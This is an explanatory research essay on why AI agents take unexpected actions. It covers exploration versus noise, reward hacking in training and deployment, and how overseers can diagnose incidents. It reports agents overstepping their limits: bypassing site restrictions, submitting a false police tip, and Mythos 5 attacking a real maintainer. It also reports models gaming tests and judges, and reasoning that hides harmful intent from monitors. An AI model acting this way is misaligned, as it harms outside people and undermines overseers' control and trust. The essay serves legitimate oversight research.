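The small loss of helpfulness is hard to interpret, because Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks yet scored almost the same as before. Either it had been failing those tasks anyway, or the model scoring it gave credit for sensible refusals. Every scenario also contained a risk, so the study can't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon harmless work.

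The explicit instruction is also weak evidence about the agents' own uncertainty, because a model could follow it by quitting whenever a task looks risky. The milder prompt is better evidence because it gave no guidance on when to stop. Under that prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of tasks and GPT-5 less than 1%. Under either prompt, quitting should do little about fixed noise, since an agent that draws a destructive command by chance has no reason to quit beforehand. This is also an inference, because Bonagiri and colleagues didn't measure exploration profiles.

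### Weighing what can be undone

Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which actions need care. A search and a bank transfer may each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the agent can simply repeat the search. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent whose actions could run directly or first go to a check, a sandbox (an isolated copy) or a person. All the main methods used the same amount of computing.

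When the system chose which actions to examine by uncertainty alone, 14.75% of 20-step runs included a seriously harmful error. When it also weighed consequences and reversibility, the figure was 7.02%. A rule that ranked actions only by consequence lowered the figure further, to 4.38%, but sent more actions to a person.

Without the part that matched the safeguard to the action's reversibility, the rate was 15.53%. This version also lost the sandbox and the human check, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking reversibility. In their simulation, Zhang, Shen and colleagues assumed that a sandbox leaves 15% of errors in place and a person 4%, compared with 42% for an ordinary check. The result depends heavily on how well those safeguards work in practice, which they didn't measure.

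It is also hard to say which actions an agent can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for full restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state completely, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Even when all three hold, restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later edits.

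They sorted 536 tools into five classes. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. A reviewer working with AI assistance rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft label for only 75, usually choosing a less reversible class for the rest. Errors in the labels would make any penalty for irreversible actions based on them inaccurate too.

Training agents to recognise irreversible actions has only partly worked. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to ask before any action that deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Before training, their base model made 94 deletions and sends without asking in one set of tests. Training greatly improved performance on familiar tools, but the model lost much of the habit of asking when it used tools it hadn't seen. An agent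 with an information bonus would be most likely to try those unfamiliar tools.

### A test with free information

If an agent tries something in order to learn, it should stop when it gets the same information without trying it. Inq, a formal agent designed by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, has this property. Its probability of following an exploratory plan is proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap, so the probability falls to zero as the expected gain does.

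A tester can apply the same idea to a language model agent:

1. Save the context just before the agent tries an unfamiliar tool, and rebuild the environment in an isolated copy.
2. Make one version that adds reliable results from earlier uses of that tool, and another that adds equally long results from a tool that has nothing to do with the task.
3. Rerun both versions many times and compare how often the agent tries the unfamiliar tool.

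The added results must match what the agent already expects of the tool. If they show the tool works better than expected, the agent may use it more because it now looks best. If they show the tool is dangerous, almost any sensible agent will avoid it. The tester can ask the agent for its estimate in a separate context, then supply results with about the same average.

In the next table, the first three agents have the same two tools as before, worth 60 and 50 points. The information lowers the second tool's standard deviation from 10 to 1. For the last agent, the unfamiliar tool already looks better than the alternative.

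| Why the agent tries the unfamiliar tool | Before the information | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Information bonus | 100% | 0% |
| Uncertainty-scaled variability | 16% | about 0% |
| Fixed noise ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) | 5% | 5% |
| The tool looks best | 100% | 100% |

About 50 reruns of each version would usually be enough to detect a fall from 16% to near zero. A fall doesn't distinguish the first two agents from each other, so the tester should also vary how many steps remain, as in the Horizon Task.

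An agent that is offered a manual and ignores it may not have noticed the manual or recognised that it would help. Putting the information directly into the context avoids that problem, although a model may still discount the information or treat the extra text as a hint to use the tool.

### A hard case on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of action that Claude models took on real systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and withheld many details to protect the organisations involved.

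Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives more detail about another incident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

An observer could call any of these actions exploration, since each involved trying something unusual, but each may have just looked best to the agent. The false tip is consistent with an agent pursuing its task, because submitting a form is an obvious way to carry out an example task when the page contains a form. Anthropic likewise describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle to a task when it should stop. The other cases are harder to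 judge from short descriptions. Claude might have used a link shortener because it expected that to work, or to find out whether it would.

Further evidence could show whether uncertainty or noise caused the agent's harmful action. A tester would have to collect it in a copy of the site, since rerunning the agent on the real site could repeat the harm.

| Change to the saved context | If it was a probe | If it was a slip | If it was pursuit of the task |
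|---|---|---|---|
| None | Often happens again | Rarely happens again | Often happens again |
| Tell the agent what the action would reveal | Stops | Stays rare | Continues |
| Add a permitted way to finish the task | Mostly continues | Stays rare | Stops |

The second row needs care when the task itself is to obtain information. If Claude was trying to reach data behind a fee, giving it the data would finish the task, so Claude would stop whether it was probing or simply pursuing the data. The tester should instead tell Claude whether the workaround succeeds, without giving it the data.

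The frequency of out-of-scope actions alone can't show whether an agent explores out of uncertainty or noise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope, affecting real people and organisations. That rate could come from chance at one decision, or from an agent that behaves this way every time it gets stuck, if it gets stuck in about a fifth of its runs. Reruns from the point just before each action would help to distinguish these explanations.

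Changing what the agent knows is more informative. In a September 2026 assessment of earlier incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This counts against the idea that it acted only because it thought the targets were simulated, or to find out whether they were. Across those incidents, the models also kept to their assigned exercises, and in some cases tried to stop the task. The continued attacks and the focus on the exercises fit pursuit of the task better than a slip or a probe. But the attempts to stop fit it less well, and the evidence of continued attacks comes from a single transcript.

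If an agent takes harmful actions in order to complete its task, the usual remedies for exploration could fail or even backfire. If the model answers without reasoning first and already prefers a harmful action, lowering the sampling temperature would make it choose that action more often. Giving it information about the workaround would change little. Giving it a permitted way to finish the task, or clear permission to leave the task unfinished, should help more.

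Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Cutting access protects outside websites whatever causes the behaviour, as long as the agent can't find another way online. But the evaluations can no longer show how Claude behaves on the live web.

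## Consequences for reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by a method the designers did not intend. For example, an agent asked to repair code might weaken the tests instead. To do this regularly, it must first discover the method and then keep using it. Exploration matters mainly for discovery, since an agent that uses a known method because it produces high scores isn't exploring.

Both steps work differently in training and in deployment. During training, a model makes thousands of attempts, often starting each in a new context, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. During a deployed episode, the weights stay fixed. The agent may have only a few dozen actions, but it can read the results of earlier ones and adjust.

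### Finding a route by chance

A model in training can discover a hack without seeking information. Suppose that chance in token sampling leads it to an unintended route once in every 1,000 attempts. The probability that the route turns up at least once in 6,400 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{6400}\approx 0.998.$$

That is a small number of attempts for a training run. With 16 tasks per update and four attempts at each, the settings that Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, list, a run gets there in 100 updates.

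A model rarely learns a loophole from one success, because each success changes the weights only slightly. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how many successes it takes. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second model as the judge that gave the rewards. Some judges accepted stock answers that contained no mathematics. Before training, the researchers recorded how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of stock answer and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in each update to get the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per update, which they call exposure.

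In all 12 main runs where a stock answer took hold, the one with the highest exposure did so first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that answer in only 6 of the 12. Each of these first answers had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before taking hold, and no stock answer with an exposure below about 1.9 took hold within the 300 updates. A route that turns up once in 1,000 attempts and always earns the reward would have an exposure of 0.26. It would almost certainly appear in such a run, but it probably wouldn't take hold.

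How much each success counts depends on the other attempts at the same problem. The training method compares eight answers and gives a rewarded answer more weight when fewer of the others succeed. If a share $q$ of the eight earn the reward, the weight is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The value is about 2.5 when one answer in eight succeeds and 0.7 when five in eight do. Hacks became established only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely earned the reward.

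Each of these answers came from a new context with no record of earlier scores, so the model could not use one attempt to plan the next. The experiment therefore shows that sampling is enough, but not whether a model would probe if it could see its earlier scores. The researchers also had to add stock answers to the model's earlier training so that it would sample them more often. Without that step, one run produced only 5 in 76,800 attempts.

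*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides further evidence from 325 training runs on coding problems. Its simulator treats each attempt as a random draw among three outcomes (correct, hacking or other) and adjusts the probabilities according to the rewards, with no term for uncertainty. After being fitted to ten runs of a small model, it predicted when hacking would reach half of a larger model's attempts, with a median error of 11.3%. This doesn't rule out information seeking, because a steady tendency to try unfamiliar routes would only raise the starting probability of hacking.

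The starting probability of hacking alone poorly predicted timing, and a model that hacked more at first could take longer to reach the halfway point. The order of the problems also affected timing, and more attempts per problem could make hacking occur earlier.

### Finding a route by probing

An agent that explores to learn how the scoring works can find a hack in far fewer attempts than one that explores at random. Suppose an agent has 20 ways to submit its work and knows that one of them scores 70 points. Of the 19 it hasn't tried, one always scores 100 because of a flaw in the scoring, and the rest score 50.

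| Agent | Finds the flaw within 20 attempts | Uses it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Information bonus large enough to try everything once | 100% | 100%, once it has tried the rest |
| Epsilon-greedy ($\varepsilon=0.1$) | 10% | 90% |
| Greedy, expecting untried ways to score below 70 | 0% | 100% |

Probing has a larger advantage when a hack takes several steps. If a hack needs three steps and an agent takes each by chance once in 100 attempts, it completes all three about once in a million attempts, and 6,400 attempts would give it less than a 1% chance of success. An agent that can see whether each step worked could search for the steps one at a time. With 100 possibilities per step, it would need at most 300 tries.

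A greedy agent may never find the flaw on its own. But if something leads it to the flaw, it has no reason to stop exploiting it, and no noise in its choices to make it stop by chance. The rigid models in the bandit tests might behave this way, missing rare hacks but continuing to use any they found.

A model that doesn't find a hack through its own exploration can learn to hack from training examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models arithmetic puzzles along with editable files that defined the problem and checked the answer. Only two learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% were hacks that had passed the automatic check. After further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in more than 80% of attempts at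 their peak, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever hacked.

Once Qwen2.5-7B had learned the hack, it used it more often when sampled with less randomness, in 85.0% of attempts at temperature 1 and 96.3% at temperature 0. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found a different hack without examples, hacked in about 60% of attempts at both temperatures.

The study can't show whether the two models that found a hack by themselves did so by probing or by chance, because it varied the examples the models had seen but not the value of learning something new.

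### Temperature and regulatory loopholes

If agents find hacks by chance, less randomness should lead to fewer discoveries. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, a larger study of regulatory loopholes. They simulated 32 real sets of rules, leaving out later amendments that closed known loopholes. A language model wrote strategies, a second model scored the outcomes, and reinforcement learning favoured high scores. The main measure was the share of the omitted amendments whose loopholes the first model rediscovered.

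Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced that share only from 0.70 to 0.57, while raising it to 1.5 increased the share to 0.80. This is the direction we would expect if loopholes were found by chance, but the averages cover only three sets of rules. The individual results are all in tenths, which suggests ten amendments per set, so the number of rediscovered loopholes probably fell from 21 to 17 out of 30. That difference could easily be random variation, since one set's share went from 0.3 to 0.6 and back to 0.3 as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

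Even a large reduction in noise may have little effect when a model gets many attempts. If a route appears once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100, its chance of appearing at least once in 6,400 attempts falls only from almost 100% to 99.8%. *Is It Thinking or Cheating? (2025)* found a similar pattern when it made a loophole harder to work out. Models took more training steps to exploit it, but all versions ended with nearly the maximum reward.

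In the regulatory study, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes across all 32 sets of rules. Sampling the same number of strategies from the untrained model, without feedback, rediscovered 53.75%. When the researchers put a growing list of closed loopholes in the untrained model's prompt, it rediscovered only 42.81%. In simulations set in invented worlds, plain sampling beat reinforcement learning by 60.6% to 52.1%. Most of the discoveries could therefore be made without feedback or training, by drawing many samples from a model that could already write such strategies.

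The model didn't necessarily find these loopholes through random exploration. It could read the rules, so it may have worked out a loophole by reasoning or remembered a real one from its training text. Liu and colleagues also closed each loophole once the model had exploited it and gave no reward for using it again, which pushed the model towards new routes however it would otherwise have explored. They never varied how much the model knew about a route or how many rounds remained, so their design can't distinguish directed from random discovery.

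### When the hack is easier to find than the task

More exploration doesn't always lead to more hacking. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of small grid worlds. In one, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a track, but the designers want it to complete laps. The models learned to move the boat back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the reward they trained on rose to about 22, while a hidden score for real progress stayed near zero. Completing laps would have raised the hidden score to about 50.

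None of the models had discovered how to complete laps before settling on the loop. With more exploration they might have found the intended route, so a greedy agent is not necessarily safer. It misses hacks that are hard to find but gets stuck on any hack that is easier to find than the intended solution.

The researchers tried to increase exploration in another grid world, which had an unsafe shortcut. When the prompt told the model to value information and visit unknown areas, the model explored more at first but settled on the shortcut soon after finding it. A small entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its token choices, made no difference to the hacking, and a bonus ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

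The prompt instructs the model to do directed exploration, while the entropy bonus adds randomness, so comparing them comes close to a useful test. But the study reports only the resulting rewards, not which squares the model chose when it knew less about some than others. Without that data, nobody can tell whether the prompt made the model seek information or just vary its movements more.

### Finding and repeating hacks in deployed agents

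A deployed agent has fewer attempts but can remember what it finds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents text games and a simulated file system containing planted shortcuts. In one experiment, three models each played 20 runs of ten word-guessing games and kept their memory between games. They often needed several games to find a file containing the answer. Once a model had opened that file in one game, it almost always did so again.

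A delay before the first hack doesn't show that a model was gradually working out how to cheat. If an agent has a constant 20% chance of opening the file in each game, about half of its runs will find it by the third game, and 11% still won't have found it after ten. An agent that wanted information for later use should look in the first game, when it has the most games left in which to use it. Another agent might start looking only after it loses, because searching the files then seems more promising than guessing. The study didn't vary the number of games remaining, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

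Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" and argue that the repetition points to deliberate exploitation. The repetition is good evidence that the later hacks weren't accidents, but weak evidence about the first one, because an agent that remembers where the answer is can take it again without exploring. Their comparison of the hack rate after an earlier hack with the overall rate also mixes different kinds of runs. If half the runs hacked in 90% of their games and the other half never did, the overall rate would be 45% and the rate after an earlier hack 90%, even if the first hack had changed nothing.

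The scoring makes the first hack still harder to interpret, because opening the file counts as a hack even if the agent only wanted to see what was in it. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may open files out of curiosity. File operations also didn't use up turns in the game, so an agent with only a tiny information bonus, or none, could look around without losing any reward.

Another of their experiments separates finding a hack from being willing to use it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 took the answer in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in none when they had to look for it. Their apparent restraint in the harder versions was therefore mostly a failure to look, although a model might also interpret being given the location as permission to use the file.

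*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks such as processing data and searching logs. Hack rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but relied less on reinforcement learning in post-training, hacked in 0.6% of cases. Every model hacked more often when the honest route became harder, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. The increase is consistent with an agent taking a shortcut because it looks better than the alternative, rather than exploring.

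Models that show their reasoning gave a reason for 72% of their hacks, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Such a reason may explain why the agent used the shortcut, but not how the agent found it.

The benchmark also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and hacking rose sharply at five. The design can't show whether information seeking caused the rise, because longer chains changed several things at once. They gave the agent a longer horizon over which to use what it learned, but also more chances to hack. With a constant 2% chance per step, the chance of at least one hack would rise from 2% in one step to 13% in seven. The fifth step was also the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself, which is Thaman's explanation for the jump.

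### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would have the agent complete small tasks in an isolated environment, submit each by one of two methods and see a score. The method the agent knows less about would have a hidden, harmless scoring flaw. The experiment would vary what the agent knows and how long it can use what it learns.

1. Show the agent three earlier scores from one method and one from the other. Vary the gap between their averages, and make sure that none of the scores reveals the flaw.
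2. Set the less-known method to give full marks to incomplete work.
3. Tell the agent that either one task or six remain.
4. In half the games, add many reliable scores from the less-known method, with the same average and still no sign of the flaw.
5. Record the first choice of method. Then let the agent continue, and record when it first submits incomplete work and how often it does so again.

The next table gives the chance that the agent chooses the less-known method first. As in the earlier examples, the agent expects 60 points from the well-known method and 50 from the less-known one, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The extra scores reduce the less-known method's standard deviation from 10 to 1. In the last row, the agent instead expects the less-known method to score higher, and the extra scores match that expectation.

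| Agent | One task left | Six left | Six left, extra scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bonus only when information is useful | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Constant taste for the unknown | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 16% | 16% | about 0% |
| Fixed noise ($\varepsilon=0.1$) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Less-known method already looks best | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Horizon Task model can then be fitted to the first choices to estimate the information bonus and decision noise, provided each combination has as many games as the Horizon Task itself needs. The tester should also run games without the flaw. The agent's first choices should be the same with and without the flaw, and if they differ, something in the set-up is revealing it.

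Finding out why an agent repeats a hack requires a separate test. The tester can start new games with a history in which exploiting the flaw has already raised the score, and describe that history either as the agent's own or as another agent's. If the agent uses the flaw equally often in both versions, it is acting on what it knows about the scores. If it uses the flaw more often when the history is described as its own, it probably also has a habit of repeating itself. Adding an honest method that scores just as well would show whether the agent still uses the flaw when doing so gains it nothing.

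The tester can check whether agents search better than chance by hiding the flaw among 100 equally likely methods and giving each agent 20 attempts. Agents that start each attempt in a new context should find the flaw about 18% of the time. Avoiding methods that have already failed would raise this only to 20%. If agents that can see their earlier scores find the flaw half the time, they must be using those scores to decide where to look.

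## Consequences for overseeing agents

Suppose a coding agent is repairing tests and, without being asked, changes the access permissions on a shared folder. The person overseeing it sees the change in the log and has to decide whether to resume the agent, restrict it or stop using it. The best choice depends on why the agent made the change.

The overseer should first pause the agent, reverse the change if possible, and save everything the agent had read up to that point. The diagnosis then takes place in an isolated copy of the system:

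1. Rerun the same context many times and count how often the agent changes the permissions again.
2. Change what the agent knows. Add reliable information about anything the action could have revealed, such as which programs can already write to the folder, and rerun.
3. Change how much of the task remains. If thirty tests were left, tell the agent that this is the last one, and rerun.
4. Make both changes together, rerun, and compare the four rates.

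The plain rerun comes first because it shows how many runs the other steps need. If the agent repeats the action in 20% of reruns, about 40 reruns of each version will usually be enough to detect a drop to zero. At 2%, the overseer needs about 400 of each. If the agent never repeats the action, the other steps have no rate to reduce, so they can't detect a drop. Overseers will often face this case because they investigate the strangest line in a long log. An agent that slips once in 10,000 actions and takes 10,000 actions a day will produce about one such line daily.

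The next table gives the pattern to expect from each cause and a response that suits it.

| Cause | Same context | More information | Little of the task left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bonus only when information is useful | Usually repeats | Stops | Stops | Provide the information before the agent goes looking for it |
| Constant taste for the unknown | Usually repeats | Stops | Continues | Let the agent try new things only in a copy |
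| Uncertainty-scaled variability | Sometimes repeats | Becomes rare | No change | Supervise closely whenever the agent enters an unfamiliar system |
| Fixed noise | Repeats at a low rate | No change | No change | Block the action, or compare several samples before acting |
| The action looks best | Usually repeats | No change | Usually no change | Change the agent's permissions, instructions or training |

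The overseer needs the version with both changes, the added information and the single remaining test, because an agent can have an ordinary reason to act differently near the end of a task. Changing the permissions might take a minute and save a minute on every later test. That is worthwhile with thirty tests left but not with one, even for an agent that knows exactly what will happen. Suppose the agent makes the change in 70 of 100 plain reruns, and in 20 of 100 when only one test is left. If the added information lowers these figures to 15 and 12, the number of tests left hardly matters, so the agent was probably acting to learn. If the figures stay near 70 and 20, it was probably acting to save time on later tests.

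The logged action may also follow from a choice the agent made much earlier. If the agent wrote an hour ago that it would open up the folder if the tests kept failing, it will nearly always do so when rerun from the last step. The overseer should therefore repeat the plain rerun from earlier points. Suppose the agent takes the action in 95% of reruns from just before it, 90% from ten steps earlier and 5% from twenty steps earlier. Something between the last two points made the action likely, so the overseer should change what the agent knows there. The agent may have made that earlier choice by chance, even if it acts consistently when rerun from later points.

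Plain reruns are useful even when an overseer has no time for other tests. If the agent repeats a harmful action in most of them, resuming it unchanged is unsafe, whatever the cause.

### What a clean set of tests can promise

Suppose the overseer makes a fix and then runs the agent 300 times without seeing the failure again. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1%, that chance is

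$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.049.$$

After 300 clean runs, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ clean runs the bound is about $3/n$, so 3,000 clean runs would lower it to 0.1%. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even a true rate of 1% may be too high, since an agent that does 1,000 such tasks would fail about ten times.

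The bound covers only conditions like those in the test, including how much the agent knew. Suppose an agent with a large information bonus is tested with twelve tools, all familiar to it. It passes all 300 runs because it has nothing new to try. Then someone installs a thirteenth tool that can delete data, and the agent tries it almost at once. Another 3,000 runs with the original twelve tools would not have revealed this risk. The bound carries over better to new conditions for an agent with fixed noise, because its noise doesn't depend on what it knows, although a new system may contain more harmful commands for it to pick by accident.

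It is therefore better to test at several levels of familiarity, for example 300 runs with known tools, 300 with one unfamiliar tool and 300 in a new system. Each group then has its own bound. The agent should also have as many steps left as it will have in real use. A short test gives an agent little reason to gather information for later, so a directed explorer can look safer than it is.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports two real examples of clean records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded whether each model attacked people outside the exercise. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried an attack through to its final stage in 300 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in 500. Claude Mythos 5 carried one through in 60% of its runs.

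The usual upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean runs is 1%, but these runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the scenario alone decided the outcome, there would be only 100 independent results, and the bound would be about 3%. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where those obstacles are absent. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of its task, which is more reassuring. However, the newer Claude models recognised that the exercise was an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so their record may not hold in situations that don't look like a test.

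### Sampling several proposals and voting

An overseer can also reduce the effect of noise while the agent is working. Before an irreversible step, the system asks the agent for its next action several times from the same context, and carries out an action only if it appears in most of the proposals. The table shows how often a harmful action goes through.

| How often the agent proposes the harmful action | One proposal | Majority of five |
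|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time in every context | 5% | 0.1% |
| 16% of the time in every context | 16% | 3% |
| 70% of the time in every context | 70% | 84% |
| Always in one context out of 20, never in the others | 5% | 5% |

The agents in the top and bottom rows do equal harm when they make a single proposal, but voting helps only the agent whose proposals vary within a context. Voting increases harm when the agent favours the harmful action. It helps a directed explorer little, because all five proposals will usually be for the same unfamiliar option. Voting reduces the risk from an agent with uncertainty-scaled variability, but it also removes much of the variation the agent learns from.

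Under a stricter rule, the agent would carry out an irreversible action only if all five proposals agree. A harmful action that appears in 5% of proposals would then be carried out about once in 3 million decisions. About 23% of the time, the rule would also block a proper action that appears in 95% of proposals, and a person could review those cases. Either rule needs a way to decide which proposals count as the same action, since an agent can write one command in many ways.

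### Whether failures vary from run to run

Voting helps only with the part of an agent's error that varies between attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured that part by giving a fixed model the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split its error into two terms:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, while variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. If an agent passes a software test with probability $p$, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to its failure rate, $1-p$. The share of error that comes from variance, which Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence", is therefore $p$.

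The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question or repair, longer attempts also had less consistent errors, but about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to make less consistent errors, though that trend was noisy.

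Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's answers over up to 32 attempts at each science question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, and bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because usually nobody can restore the earlier state between attempts. Voting on proposals avoids this problem for a single step but doesn't compare whole courses of action.

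An agent's runs can vary even if it has no fixed noise. Suppose an agent always tries an unfamiliar tool once and keeps using it only if the first try works, which happens half the time. Its runs will split evenly between keeping the tool and dropping it, so the variance is as high as it can be. Yet the agent makes no random choices, and rerunning it from any saved context would always produce the same action. In the multiple-choice experiments, the prompt also contained different examples on each attempt, so even a model with no randomness could have given varying answers.

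The increase with length could also come from either noise or uncertainty. Fixed noise could explain it because longer runs contain more chances for error. But models also reason for longer on harder questions, where they probably know less, so variability that grows with uncertainty would produce the same trend.

RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* questions what the results mean for safety, arguing that a high share of variance does not indicate how large the error is. On the software test, for example, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a variance share of 99%, while one that fails 99% of the time has a share of 1%. An overseer therefore needs to know the failure rate as well as the share.

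RobertM also argues that the paper largely assumes that models don't hide their goals. Hägele and colleagues partly allow for this kind of concern. They believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that consistent errors could dominate where the training objective is wrong. An agent that has learned to exploit a flawed score would make such errors.

A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. It focuses on the main comparison, which groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them. The comparison between attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but an attempt may run long because something has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Overseers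 can therefore treat long reasoning as a warning sign, but cutting it short may not make an agent more consistent.

### When telling the agent more changes nothing

The incident that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated shows how much the first two steps of the diagnosis can reveal. In July 2026, Mythos 5 left the scope of a security exercise and took hostile actions against a real software maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed in the real world.

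Järviniemi and colleagues started from a summary of the agent's work, made just before one of the harmful steps. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing it did could reach the real internet. In some replays, they edited the summary in up to 16 ways to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16.

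The edits did not lower the rate of misconduct. Mythos 5 continued the misconduct in all 25 replays that contained every edit, which puts the true rate for that context above about 89% with 95% confidence. A rare slip would not repeat so reliably. The result also counts against the idea that the model was testing whether the target was real, or that it had made an honest mistake and would stop once corrected.

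One of the 16 edits even stated that the route would not lead to the data the model had to retrieve. An agent that accepted this would have had little reason to test or use the route. Mythos 5 may have discounted the summary. As it continued, it told the researchers more and more often that the target was simulated and that the attack would help. A second model reviewed Mythos 5's tool results and judged that they contradicted these claims in 18 of 25 runs.

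The replays don't show how the misconduct began, because each one started after the model had already acted against the target, with a summary that still listed further steps against it. Most runs of the original evaluation stayed within scope, so the misconduct may have started through chance or exploration and only later become persistent. Reruns from earlier points could show where it started. All the replays also had the same 50-turn limit, so they can't show whether the model would have behaved differently with less of the task left.

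An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts did. When given an added section with instructions not to attack and to reverse what it had done, the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An overseer who sees this pattern should clearly prohibit the action and also block it technically, since the instruction alone would leave a substantial risk.

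### Reading intent from reasoning traces

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often explained its conduct by stating that the target was part of the simulation. An overseer can test such an explanation by removing its basis and rerunning the agent. Some of the edits removed details the model had cited as evidence, and it continued anyway, so its behaviour probably did not depend on its stated belief.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the target was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that it was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks encourages it, but acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect. Anthropic found a similar bias in related incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misread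 evidence that it was on the real internet.

A trace may also contain no sign of a problem. In replays where models continued the attack, 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that looks for a stated intention to cause harm would miss many of the other runs. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified.

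Overseers should not rely on questioning an agent instead of rerunning it, because its answers may not match its behaviour. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked when they said that doing so would cause harm. The gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question, and was clear in only three models when they were asked just whether the target was real.

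Some logs contain a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, which adds another source of error. Refusals to continue appeared in 15% to 45% of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model. The researchers think the model writing the summaries produced these refusals, so an overseer might attribute to the agent a refusal it never made.

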